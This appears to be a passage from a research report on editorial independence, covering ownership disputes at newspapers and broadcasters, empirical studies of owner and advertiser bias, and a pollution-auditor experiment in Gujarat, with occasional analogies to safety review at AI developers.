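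The Canadian publisher Thomson tested this in 2007 by offering to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53 per cent of the merged business. The trustees could have stopped the deal, which supporters expected to give the agency greater resources. Instead, they exempted Woodbridge from the numerical limit on ownership, their most concrete rule, in return for its promise to support the principles, which would then apply to the whole merged company. The trustees kept the founders share, so they can still act if a future owner breaks that promise.

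Journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde have the right to approve any new controlling shareholder. They lost control of the paper in 2010, when its debts forced them to accept three wealthy investors, Pierre Bergé, Xavier Niel and Matthieu Pigasse. In 2018 Pigasse sold almost half of his stake to the Czech energy magnate Daniel Křetínský. The journalists feared that Křetínský would eventually take control, so they demanded the approval right. In September 2019 more than 400 of them signed a public appeal. Niel accepted the demand, and Pigasse followed under pressure. Křetínský never gained control and later agreed to sell his interest to Niel. The journalists won the right during the dispute it was meant to settle, when the investors had an immediate reason to avoid a public fight, and they have not had to use it against a bidder who insisted on a vote.

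These trusts last longer than promises made when a newspaper is sold, mainly because the owner cannot ask a minister to release it from a trust's rules. Some AI developers have adopted trusts for similar reasons. But trustees still have to decide when money matters more than a rule, and the trustees at both Reuters and The Observer accepted the deal when they faced that choice.

### An advertiser inside the wall

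At the Los Angeles Times, the pressure came from a business partner and the paper's own management. Mark Willes, the head of its parent company from 1995, wanted editors and business managers to work closely together, and said he would use a bazooka, if necessary, to blow a hole in the wall between them. In October 1999, the paper published a special issue of its Sunday magazine about the Staples Center, a new sports arena in the city. The issue brought in about $2 million in advertising. Neither its reporters nor its readers knew that the paper's business side had agreed to split the profit with the arena.

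The staff found out later that month, when other publications reported the arrangement. More than 300 journalists signed a protest petition, and Otis Chandler, the retired publisher who had built the paper's reputation, sent the newsroom a message condemning the management. The publisher, Kathryn Downing, apologised and said she had not understood the ethical problem. The paper assigned its media critic, David Shaw, to investigate his own employers, and printed his long account in December. It also adopted written rules that barred sharing advertising revenue with the subjects of its coverage. The Tribune Company bought the parent company in 2000, and Willes and Downing left.

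The editors could not protect the issue from a conflict of interest they didn't know about, although nobody had to tell a reporter what to write and the articles might have been the same without the deal. Guaranteed access to information, in this case the paper's contracts, would have let the editors object before publication. A safety reviewer at an AI developer is in the same position if she doesn't know that the company has already promised a model to a customer, or that a large payment depends on the model's release.

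### American owners since 2024

The contract that failed to protect Brauchli gave the Wall Street Journal's editorial page editor the final say over the page's positions. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and Patrick Soon-Shiong, a medical entrepreneur, made no comparable public promise when they bought the Washington Post and the Los Angeles Times. In October 2024 both stopped their papers from endorsing Kamala Harris for president after editorial staff had begun preparing the endorsements.

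Bezos wrote that endorsements did not influence elections and created an impression of bias when Americans distrusted the press. He acknowledged that the timing was poor and denied any bargain with Donald Trump, who had met the head of Bezos's space company on the day of the announcement. Soon-Shiong said that he had asked his editorial board for a factual comparison of the candidates' policies, and that the board had chosen to say nothing. Critics thought both owners were protecting their other interests in case Trump won. At the Post, more than 200,000 readers cancelled their subscriptions within days, and several members of the editorial board stepped down. Mariel Garza, who ran the Los Angeles Times editorial page, resigned.

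Owners have traditionally had a say in endorsements, so withholding one is a much weaker sign of interference than killing a news story. Bezos went further in February 2025, when he told the Post's opinion section to support personal liberties and free markets, and the section's editor resigned. *The Political Economy of the US Media System* (Baydoun, Shams and Pickard, 2025) cites the decision on endorsements as evidence that news companies are vulnerable to commercial pressure and political capture, though the motive for that decision remains unproven. Both owners had the legal right to act without anyone's consent.

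Trump sued the television network CBS over how its programme *60 Minutes* had edited an interview with Harris. In April 2025 the programme's executive producer resigned, saying he could no longer make independent decisions about it. CBS's parent company, Paramount, needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator, to merge with the film company Skydance. Paramount paid $16 million to settle the lawsuit in July 2025, and the FCC then allowed the merger, as the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How US media consolidation endangers press freedom* recounts. Paramount said the lawsuit and the merger were unrelated.

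Skydance did make written commitments about the news, but to the regulator. It promised a diversity of viewpoints and an ombudsman who would examine complaints of bias and report to the company's president. This kind of ombudsman handles complaints about journalists from people outside the newsroom and gives journalists no way to complain about the owner.

In October 2025 David Ellison, the head of the merged company, appointed Bari Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News. She had founded The Free Press, an online publication that Ellison bought at about the same time, and had no professional experience in television news. That December she held back a 60 Minutes report on a prison in El Salvador where the United States had sent deported migrants, because she wanted to give the Trump administration more time to comment. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, considered the decision political, and the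 report aired in January. In May 2026 the network removed Alfonsi, correspondent Cecilia Vega and the programme's two senior editors. It then fired a third correspondent, Scott Pelley, after he accused Weiss of "murdering" the show, according to CinemaBlend's *60 Minutes Alum On The Show’s Bari Weiss Era And One Thing*.

Pelley and Vega say their superiors pressed them to bias their reporting. Bill Whitaker, who stayed, says he took his own complaint about interference to Weiss (Swann, 2026, *How Bari Weiss Responded After A 60 Minutes Veteran Confronted Her*). Weiss denies any bias, and Tony Dokoupil, the network's evening news anchor, says he has seen none.

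The best-documented dispute of autumn 2026 was over Lesley Stahl's report on violence by Israeli settlers in the West Bank. In the Daily Beast's *MAGA-Curious CBS Boss’ Bust-Up With ‘60 Minutes’ Legend Leaks*, unnamed insiders claimed that Weiss and her deputy had demanded broad changes, that the deputy had suggested postponing the report and that Stahl had talked of quitting. CBS called this account a "ludicrous, twisted narrative" and said the piece had received far fewer edits than most. Salon's *Bari Weiss' pro-MAGA CBS News pivot is falling flat* (2026) argued that even the network's version conceded an internal fight, but in the statement Salon quoted, CBS acknowledged only that the piece had been edited. The report ran on the planned Sunday.

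An outsider can't easily tell interference from editing in such a case, because asking for another interview or postponing a weak story is an editor's job. The argument that Weiss has interfered rests on a pattern across many stories, and most of the evidence for that pattern comes from people who left on bad terms or won't give their names. A traditional firewall would not settle the matter, because an editor already has the right to decide. Ellison chose that editor without needing the consent of anyone like the independent directors of The Times. In late November 2026 Weiss was still in charge, and Stahl, Whitaker and Jon Wertheim were still on the programme, according to CinemaBlend's *Why 60 Minutes Veteran Lesley Stahl Is Supposedly Unhappy With CBS News’*. By then Ellison's company had also merged with Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN.

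One group of local television newsrooms has gained a stronger protection, largely by accident. Nexstar, the largest owner of American television stations, agreed in 2025 to buy its rival Tegna for $6.2 billion. The combined company would own 265 stations and reach 80 per cent of households, more than double the legal limit, according to KIOS's *2 local TV giants merged. Then a court stepped in* (2026). Trump endorsed the deal in February 2026. Eight states sued on 18 March. The next day the FCC waived the limit, the Justice Department ended its review and Nexstar completed the purchase within an hour.

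Nexstar says its merger with Tegna will strengthen local stations and support investment in journalism. Its lawyers told the court that the FCC's order commits the company to expand local news, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Nexstar's acquisition of Tegna until antitrust suit resolved*. Critics expect Nexstar to dismiss staff and run the same reports on several stations. They also doubt its independence from the government because it took the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's programme off its ABC stations in September 2025 after the FCC's chairman criticised him.

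On 17 April, California federal judge Troy Nunley ordered Nexstar to keep Tegna separate until a trial. Nexstar may not influence Tegna's management, and Tegna's own people must keep control of newsroom staff, operations and programming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks Nexstar-Tegna deal, throwing $6.2-billion merger into doubt* (2026). The states sued to protect competition, but the order also works as an editorial guarantee that a court can enforce.

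Even so, three Nexstar officials joined Tegna's board, and the companies did not tell the court. In August Nunley ruled that the appointments violated his order (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*). He made clear that nobody affiliated with Nexstar could serve as a Tegna director and admonished the companies for their silence, according to Law360's *Nexstar Execs Can't Be On Tegna Board, Judge Clarifies*. The Dow Jones committee, which also found out late, had accepted Brauchli's resignation. Nunley, by contrast, had the other side's lawyers watching for breaches and no relationship with the owner to preserve.

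The protection may not last, because Nexstar has asked an appeals court to narrow the order so that it can absorb most of Tegna and keep only the stations in 31 overlapping markets separate. At a hearing on 17 November, the judges asked how that would work (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Probes Nexstar Plan To Carve Out Tegna Stations*). By then, 13 states had joined the challenge (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). A jury trial could follow in 2027. If Nexstar wins, the newsrooms will lose their separation.

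### The European Media Freedom Act

The European Union has made editorial independence a legal duty for news companies through its European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025. Article 6 requires them to take measures "that they deem appropriate" to guarantee the independence of editorial decisions. The measures should let editors decide freely within the company's established editorial line and ensure that the company discloses conflicts of interest that could affect the news. Companies must also publish who owns them.

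The act's wording leaves owners considerable freedom. An owner can set the editorial line, and the company decides which safeguards are appropriate. The act does not require independent directors, a vote for journalists or removal protection for editors. In a similar endorsement dispute in Europe, the owner might be acting lawfully if they had first announced a policy of neutrality. The disclosure rule would matter more in a case like the Staples Center's, because the paper would have to reveal its interest.

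Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act requires governments to assess mergers that could significantly affect the range of media or editorial independence, and to consider what safeguards the merging companies offer. The British government's review of the Times sale was similar, but the act makes such reviews standard. The act also bars governments from interfering in editorial decisions and, with narrow exceptions, from forcing journalists to reveal their sources.

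The European Commission began enforcing the act in December 2025 by opening a case against Hungary, which it accused of failing to meet several requirements, including those on interference with journalists and media companies. Hungary had already asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul parts of the law. Such a case can end in a court judgement and fines for the country, but it does little for a journalist with a complaint about a private owner. That journalist has to rely on national regulators and courts.

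### Pressure and protection that leave no record

Nearly every dispute described here became public because somebody resigned, went on strike, leaked or sued. Successful pressure usually leads to none of these. An editor who drops a story to avoid an argument has no reason to announce it, and one who shares the owner's views may never have the argument. The directors of The Times observed that an owner was unlikely to nominate an editor who disagreed with him.

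A recent court case revealed some of this pressure. In April 2026 the FCC ordered eight stations owned by the television network ABC to renew their licences years early, one day after Trump had demanded that the network fire Kimmel. ABC and its owner, Disney, sued. On 25 November a federal judge halted the early reviews and found that the threat had already changed what ABC showed. According to Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*, the network had livestreamed a speech by Trump in July, and had put Kimmel's interview with a political candidate on YouTube instead of broadcasting it. Viewers could not have known that the threat had influenced these decisions, and ABC had a reason to admit it only because doing so helped its lawsuit.

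It is just as hard to tell when a guarantee has worked. In Evans's first months at The Times, he told Leveson, Murdoch suggested that he attack the royal family over an increase in its public allowance. Evans checked the figures, found that Murdoch had misread them and did not run the story. The Sun ran it anyway, and Murdoch said nothing more to Evans about it. The undertakings, then less than a year old, may have made Murdoch careful, or he may equally not have wanted to quarrel with a new editor he still liked. Evans could not have known which, and he might never have told the story if the two had not later fallen out.

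The named cases therefore can't show how often owners get their way. They are better evidence of how guarantees fail, because the same weaknesses recur under different owners: editors leave by agreement, guardians learn too late, and owners choose the editors they have promised not to instruct. To find out how often pressure changes the news, researchers have to compare many outlets' coverage before and after a change of owner or advertiser, including outlets where nobody complained.

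## The measured effect of owners and advertisers on news

An outlet's coverage changes over time even when its owner stays the same, because the news changes. To measure a new owner's effect, researchers need to know what the outlet would have published under the old one. They usually estimate this from similar outlets that kept their owners, assuming that without the change in ownership, the outlet's coverage would have changed by the same amount as theirs. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

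### Outlets that changed hands

Sinclair Broadcast Group, an American television company with a reputation for conservative coverage, completed its purchase of a smaller group, Bonten Media, on 1 September 2017. Ten of the stations it acquired produced their own news. In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) compared these ten with other stations in the same local markets. They collected transcripts of weekday news broadcasts from June to December, split them into two-and-a-half-minute segments, and used software to estimate how much of each segment concerned national politics, local politics or other topics, such as crime.

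After the sale, the share of news devoted to national politics rose by 1.7 percentage points at the stations Sinclair bought and fell by 1.3 points at neighbouring stations it did not buy. If the acquired stations would otherwise have followed their neighbours, Sinclair's effect was an increase of 3 points, about a quarter of the average share in the sample. The share devoted to local politics fell by 2 points at the acquired stations and 0.6 points at the neighbouring ones, so the estimated effect there was a loss of 1.4 points. The results were almost the same when Martin and McCrain compared each programme only with its own earlier broadcasts.

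They also measured political slant, by checking how closely a station's phrases resembled those of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. After Sinclair bought them, the acquired stations moved to the right relative to their neighbours by about one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a station and the average. Nearly all of this difference came from the neighbours, which moved 0.021 to the left on the paper's scale, while the acquired stations moved 0.002 to the right. The difference is Sinclair's effect only if the acquired stations would also have moved left without the sale. That is plausible because the two groups had followed similar trends before the sale, but it can't be observed.

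Viewers do not seem to have wanted the change. The acquired stations lost about 600 households per programme, or 2.5 per cent of a typical audience, though a drop that small could be due to chance. Politics may not have been the main motive either. Coverage of Donald Trump's scandals increased about as much as coverage of foreign policy, although a conservative owner might have preferred to play the scandals down. Martin and McCrain pointed to cost, since a company can produce one national report and broadcast it on all its stations. If they are right, much of Sinclair's influence came through what Murdock called allocative power, and a promise not to instruct editors would have done little to prevent it. The study's main weakness is that it covers only ten stations, one buyer and four months of broadcasts after the sale.

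*Changing Owners, Changing Content* (Archer and Clinton, 2017) compared the Wall Street Journal with the New York Times before and after Rupert Murdoch agreed to buy the Journal in August 2007. Six people read every weekday front-page story and unsigned editorial in both papers from 2007 and 2008. The share of front-page stories that dealt with politics rose from 30 to 47 per cent at the Journal and from 60 to 67 per cent at the Times, so the Journal's increase was about 10.5 percentage points larger. The amount of politics in the editorials did not change at either paper.

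The obvious alternative explanation is the 2008 presidential election, which might have affected a business newspaper more than a general one. To test this, Archer and Clinton added three months from the election year of 2004, when politics made up 39 per cent of the Journal's front page and 60 per cent of the Times's. They concluded that an election could not fully explain the later rise, but their figures make this less certain. The Times had the same level of political coverage in 2004 as in early 2007, while the Journal had almost 9 points more in the election year. The gap between the papers was therefore 21 points in 2004, 30 points just before the sale and 19 points after it, so it narrowed by only 2 points from 2004. Three months is a small sample, and Archer and Clinton found similar patterns when they compared the Journal with USA Today and the Washington Post, but the new owner's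 effect may well be smaller than 10 points.

Counts of business news point more clearly to a lasting change. According to Pew Research Center's *So, Just How Different Is Rupert Murdoch's New Wall Street?* (2008), coverage of corporate America fell from 30 to 14 per cent of the front page in the first three months after Murdoch's company took control in December 2007. Those months included the presidential primaries. But Pew Research Center (2011) found that business still made up only 18 per cent of the front page in 2010 and 20 per cent in early 2011, after a temporary rise during the recession.

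The Journal is also one of the few outlets in these studies with a strong written guarantee, a contract that gave its managing editor authority over all news decisions. Pew's first count ended in March 2008, a month before Marcus Brauchli resigned, so the front page had begun to change under the editor the contract protected. Brauchli wrote that the new owners had not imposed their views on him. He may have liked the new direction or guessed what they wanted. Archer and Clinton could not tell whether the change reflected Murdoch's taste or a plan to win readers, and an editor with full authority can go along with either.

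### Owners with a direct financial interest

Playing down facts that could cost a newspaper's owner money is a more serious form of influence than putting more politics on the front page. The American Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened limits on television ownership, and some newspaper companies stood to gain from the change. In *Corporate ownership and news bias*, Gilens and Hertzman (2000) compared coverage of the proposal in those companies' papers with coverage in papers whose owners had no such interest, and found substantial differences that matched the owners' financial interests.

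The owners' interest was specific and known in advance, so this study is a closer test of commercial pressure than the Sinclair purchase. But it lacks a comparison over time. Companies that own television stations may differ from other newspaper companies in size, location or politics, and their papers might have covered the law differently even without that interest.

The same act gave existing broadcasters free use of airwaves worth between $11 billion and $70 billion. Snider and Page concluded in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?* that the broadcasters' interests had affected their news coverage, despite the separation between business and editorial staff. They warned against generalising from this case because the stakes were extraordinarily high. That warning is sensible for ordinary news, but a release decision at an AI developer can also involve billions of dollars, so the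 broadcasters' case may resemble it more closely than most newsroom disputes do.

Such cases are hard to find because, as another paper titled *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?* argues, news companies have most to gain from slanting coverage in ways that outsiders cannot verify. Anyone who demands a "smoking gun" will therefore miss most of the bias, and the paper recommends that regulators act on the appearance of a conflict instead. Under that standard, however, an outlet that resisted its owner would have no way to clear itself.

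### Comparing kinds of owner

Pew Research Center's *Does Ownership Matter in Local Television News?* (2003) compared whole categories of owners. It graded 172 American newscasts, containing some 23,000 stories, from A to F. Fourteen television news professionals chose the criteria, which included the number of sources in a story, the effort put into it and its relevance to the community. Companies with three stations or fewer earned an A for 30 per cent of their newscasts, against 12 per cent for the ten largest groups. Consultants hired by the television networks objected that some stations appeared more than once. When the researchers counted each station only once, the difference grew slightly, to 33 against 12 per cent.

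The sample included only 23 newscasts from small companies, so the result depends on about seven good ones. The team also first reported that the largest groups were twice as likely as small companies to earn an F, but after it corrected a weighting error, there was almost no difference.

Several other results contradicted common beliefs. Locally owned stations earned an A in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for stations with out-of-town owners. Stations whose owner also had a newspaper in the same city did better than average, but there were only six of them and Pew Research Center warned that they might be unusual. A University of Missouri researcher also found that such stations aired one or two more minutes of local news per broadcast, according to *Cross ownership has positive effect on local media coverage, researcher finds* (2008). These findings give some support to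 the view that a richer, more integrated company can produce better news.

Pew Research Center found no discernible difference between stations that had changed owners and those that had not, perhaps because some buyers improved their stations and others weakened them. This is compatible with the Sinclair study, since one buyer can have a clear effect even if the average buyer has none. A safeguard may therefore be worth having because of a minority of owners.

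The best-known evidence that owners matter little comes from *What Drives Media Slant?*, in which Gentzkow and Shapiro measured the political language of American daily newspapers. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation between papers, and the identity of the owner explained far less. Most owners apparently sell the kind of paper their readers want. Sinclair departed from its audience's preferences at its new stations and lost a few viewers. Gentzkow and Shapiro's result shows that such behaviour does not explain much of the difference between papers across a whole country, but it does not show how much a determined owner can change a single paper.

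### Advertisers

Advertisers want favourable mentions, but a magazine that praises them may simply think that their products are good. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, chose mutual funds to get round this problem, because anyone can look up a fund's past returns and costs. They studied five publications between 1997 and 2002: the magazines Money, Kiplinger's Personal Finance and SmartMoney, and two newspapers, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Their basic equation, in simplified form, is

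chance of a mention = a + (γ × advertising in that publication) + other factors

where a is a constant and γ (gamma) measures how much the chance rises with each extra dollar that the fund's company has spent on advertising there in the past year. The other factors include the fund's returns, costs and independent rating, how often other publications mentioned it, and how much the company spent on advertising everywhere. If editors ignored advertisers, γ should be zero.

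The effect of advertising on favourable mentions was clearly above zero at all three magazines. When a company spent $1 million on advertising in SmartMoney, the chance that one of its funds received a favourable mention doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. For the same spending, it more than doubled from 0.08 per cent at Kiplinger's and rose from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent at Money. A fund that received a favourable mention attracted new investment worth 7 to 15 per cent of its assets over the following year.

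Reuter and Zitzewitz found no such connection at the two newspapers. Firewalls could explain this, but there are at least two other explanations. Fund companies supplied 15 to 28 per cent of the magazines' advertising revenue and less than 4 per cent of either newspaper's, so the papers had little revenue to lose. And the Journal column that the study covered reported news about funds and rarely recommended any, so its writers had fewer chances to favour advertisers.

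Readers lost surprisingly little from the bias. When Reuter and Zitzewitz predicted which funds the magazines would have chosen without it, those funds did about as well as the ones the magazines actually recommended. There were so many similar funds that an editor could favour advertisers without picking worse funds. Readers would have done better with the cheapest funds of each type than with the magazines' recommendations. The main weakness of the study is that companies choose where to advertise. If they choose magazines whose readers are well suited to their funds in ways that ratings and returns do not capture, bias does not explain all of the link between advertising and recommendations.

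Car recalls are a harder test because readers have a strong interest in the news that the advertiser wants to keep quiet. Beattie, Durante, Knight and Sen (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, compared carmakers' advertising in American newspapers with the papers' coverage of safety recalls. Papers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more regularly with them over the previous two years. Competition for readers from other newspapers reduced the bias, while competition for advertising from online platforms increased it. They also found suggestive evidence that weaker coverage led to more road deaths. The advertising was not randomly assigned in this study either, so carmakers may have advertised most in places where papers would have covered recalls differently anyway.

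An older study found the same pattern in coverage of smoking. According to *A Friendly Turn*, a presentation on advertising and the news, Weis and Burke found in 1986 that magazines with tobacco advertisers reported less on the link between smoking and lung cancer. Together these studies suggest that General Motors' open boycott of the Wall Street Journal in 1954 was the exception, and that advertisers can benefit without making threats if editors know who the advertisers are.

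### Why film reviews showed no bias

*Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2017), the most careful study to find no bias, tested whether critics were kinder to films from their own company's studio. News Corporation owned 20th Century Fox and newspapers that reviewed its films, and Time Warner owned Warner Bros. and magazines such as Time. Because a critic might like Fox films for honest reasons, the study also compared reviews of matched films, and reviews of the same films by critics elsewhere. It found no systematic bias in the scores or in the choice of which films to review. The data, from 1985 to 2010, were precise enough to rule out a bias as small as one extra star, out of four, in every 13 reviews.

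DellaVigna and Hermle credited reputation. Dozens of critics review a major film in the same week, websites list their scores side by side, and readers who see the film can judge for themselves. Readers will notice a critic who keeps praising the parent company's failures, and one generous review among dozens does little for the studio. With mutual funds, by contrast, readers don't learn for years whether the advice was good, and nobody notices the fund that a magazine left out.

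Owners, too, seem to have less influence on coverage where readers can compare news sources. *Media Ownership and News Coverage of International Conflict* (Baum and Zhukov, 2018) found that newspapers with the same owner tended to cover conflicts similarly, but less so where the local market offered plenty of varied, serious news. Ownership mattered more in countries without a free press.

Another possible explanation for the film result is that nobody at the studios tried to influence the critics. Researchers can't tell from published reviews whether critics resisted pressure or never felt any.

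An internal safety finding at an AI developer is more like the fund recommendation than the film review. At release, few outsiders can run the same tests on the model, and they cannot see results the company left out. This changes somewhat after release, when thousands of people use the model and some look for dangers. A developer that expects them to find a problem quickly has a reason to report it first. That incentive is weakest for dangers that take months of skilled work to detect.

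### The balance of the findings

In *Does Media Ownership Matter for Journalistic Content?*, Theine, Bartsch and Tröger (2025) reviewed 56 studies of ownership published between 2000 and 2023. They classed 33 as showing a strong influence on content, 13 a weak influence, 7 no influence and 3 as unclear, and they called the evidence overwhelming.

The review's count of studies is less reliable than it appears. The review classed a study as finding strong influence if its text used words such as "significant" or "systematic", which describe how sure researchers are of an effect rather than how large it is. It counted Gentzkow and Shapiro's study as evidence of weak influence, although that study's main finding was that owners explain little of newspapers' slant. Journals may also be less willing to publish studies that find no influence, and researchers tend to study owners they already suspect.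 The review points to three studies of Murdoch and his companies that all found an influence, but the study of film reviews, which also covered News Corporation, found none. On the other hand, the review leaves out Martin and McCrain, whose comparison over time is stronger evidence than many of the studies it includes.

One of the seven negative results covers the Washington Post from 2008 to 2017, a period that included the first years under Jeff Bezos. Bezos stopped the paper's presidential endorsement in 2024. Even if the earlier finding was correct, it could have given false comfort, because an owner who has not intervened can still do so later. Most of the 56 studies cover five years or less, which may be too short to detect an intervention a decade after the purchase.

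The review also shows that the research is uneven. Twenty-two of the studies deal only with the United States, and just eight compare countries. Only nineteen consider public broadcasters or outlets owned by foundations, parties and other non-commercial bodies. This makes the research less useful for understanding AI developers, some of which have a trust or a nonprofit in their ownership structure.

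### What journalists report

Content data cannot include stories that nobody wrote, so researchers have to ask the staff about them. In 2000 Pew and the Columbia Journalism Review surveyed nearly 300 American journalists and news executives about self-censorship. About a quarter said they had deliberately avoided newsworthy stories, and nearly as many said they had softened a story's tone to benefit their employer. In total, 41 per cent said they had done one or both.

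Respondents also said why stories went unreported in the trade generally. Some 35 per cent said this happened at least sometimes because the news would hurt the company's financial interests, and 29 per cent because it would hurt advertisers. Far more, 77 per cent, said journalists avoided important but dull stories. The desire for a large audience is also a commercial pressure, but no owner or advertiser needs to exert it, and a rule that keeps advertising staff out of the newsroom does not reduce it.

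Answers like these are hard to interpret because people may be reluctant to admit their own compromises and too ready to assume that colleagues make them. In Nyilasy and Reid's survey of American newspaper editors, published in 2011, 70 to 90 per cent said they had experienced pressure from advertisers, but the overwhelming majority said they did not give in. In 1996, editors at the three magazines in Reuter and Zitzewitz's study also denied in print that advertisers influenced their content. They may have been sincere, since Reuter and Zitzewitz allowed that the bias could be unconscious, and an editor who always grants the advertising department's fair requests may not remember any unfair ones.

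Private papers can reveal some of the influence that surveys miss. Archer and Clinton cite a study by Daniel Chomsky of the correspondence between Arthur Hays Sulzberger, then owner and publisher of the New York Times, and his top editor, Turner Catledge. Between 1956 and 1962 Sulzberger sent Catledge 156 suggestions for stories, and Catledge sometimes passed the memos on as his own. A reporter who received one of these would have answered truthfully in a survey that the owner had never asked for anything. Chomsky also found that owners publicise their views so that reporters can adjust their coverage without instructions.

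Interviews also show what staff think the rules are, which content data miss. The editors and managers whom Cornia and colleagues interviewed in Europe no longer treated separation as the norm. They described a new norm that combines traditional editorial values with collaboration, adaptation and business thinking, and said that editors could work with commercial colleagues on new products and still decide what to publish. If they are right, editors lose little independence by cooperating. But most of the interviewees held senior posts and were responsible for the change they were defending, and Cornia and colleagues did not check whether coverage had changed. A junior reporter might have given a different account, and someone who had stopped proposing stories about a sponsor might not have noticed any change.

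### Studies of pressure, not of firewalls

Almost all of this research measures how far coverage follows the interests of owners or advertisers, and it seldom records which protections the newsroom had. The review by Theine and colleagues sorts studies by owner, country, medium and type of influence, but has no category for internal rules. According to Benson, the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker had already complained in 1994 that American researchers kept comparing newspaper chains with independent papers, and asked them to also study controls other than ownership. Benson suggests that these could include journalists' associations inside newsrooms, ethical charters and Sweden's law on responsible editors.

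Swedish law gives editors authority over what they print, and such rules might affect coverage. Theine and colleagues report that Benson, Neff and Hessérus found much more public service news in Sweden than in the United States or France, whatever the type of owner. However, Sweden differs from the other two countries in many ways, including its politics and its readers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one law.

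A direct test would compare newly acquired papers with and without a guarantee of editorial independence. The comparison could mislead because sellers and governments demand guarantees from buyers they distrust, as they did from Murdoch in 1981 and 2007. The protected papers would then have the more intrusive owners. Suppose that critical coverage of the owner's other businesses fell by 10 per cent at papers without a guarantee and by 4 per cent at papers with one. The 6-point difference would understate the guarantees' effect, and coverage might even fall further at the protected papers although every guarantee did some good. The difference could instead overstate the effect if owners who intend to interfere refuse to buy papers with strict rules.

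Researchers could avoid both errors by studying a protection that neither the owner nor the newsroom chose. The American court order that keeps Tegna's newsrooms separate from Nexstar nearly meets that condition, because the states obtained it to protect competition. If the appeals court narrows the order as Nexstar has asked, Nexstar will own some stations with a legal firewall and others without one. Martin and McCrain's method would suit a comparison of the two groups, although the protected stations would all be in markets where Nexstar already owns a competitor.

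## Evidence from finance, pollution auditing and accident inquiries

The clearest test of whether a firewall works would be to give one to some organisations, chosen at random, and not to others. Nobody seems to have done this with newspapers, but four economists did something similar with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Like editors and safety reviewers, auditors there often had findings that would cost somebody money, in their case the client.

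### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to send a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff had to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors whose reports proved inaccurate. But plants paid on average only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

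*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed these arrangements for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom it had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

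The plants therefore could no longer choose, dismiss or underpay their auditors, and outsiders reviewed the auditors' work. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges checked a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare both sets of audits with independent measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for dust from boilers, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors reported 73 per cent of their dust readings as between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings fell in that range. An invented figure in that range makes a plant appear to comply without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

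The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, but auditors still put 39 per cent of dust readings just under the limit at the plants with new rules, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. They reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had. Because this compares the same firms, honest firms joining the new scheme can't explain the difference. This suggests that hiring people of good character may not be enough to make a company's safety reviews reliable.

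About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Nearly all of the improvement was in water rather than air. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

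The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because only the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, cleaned up. Closure notices and orders to cut off a plant's power made up over 70 per cent of the regulator's responses when inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but fewer than 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate information changed behaviour only where someone with the authority to act on it was likely to do so.

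Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each part of the package contributed, because they had too few plants to test the parts separately. The parts also depend on one another. A central fund achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Two findings offer clues about individual parts, though neither comes from random assignment. When pay for accuracy began in 2010, reported pollution at the plants with new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trends. At ordinary plants, audit firms that had recently had a surprise check reported more accurately afterwards. Both findings fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, in that the checks made careful work measurable, so the employer could safely reward it.

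The Indian policy blog gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was a straw man. It argued that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors whom the polluter selects and pays, and that the study's real value was in overcoming resistance inside the regulator. This is a fair point about Gujarat, but the system the blog calls indefensible is normal elsewhere. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, and AI developers usually choose and pay their outside assessors. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

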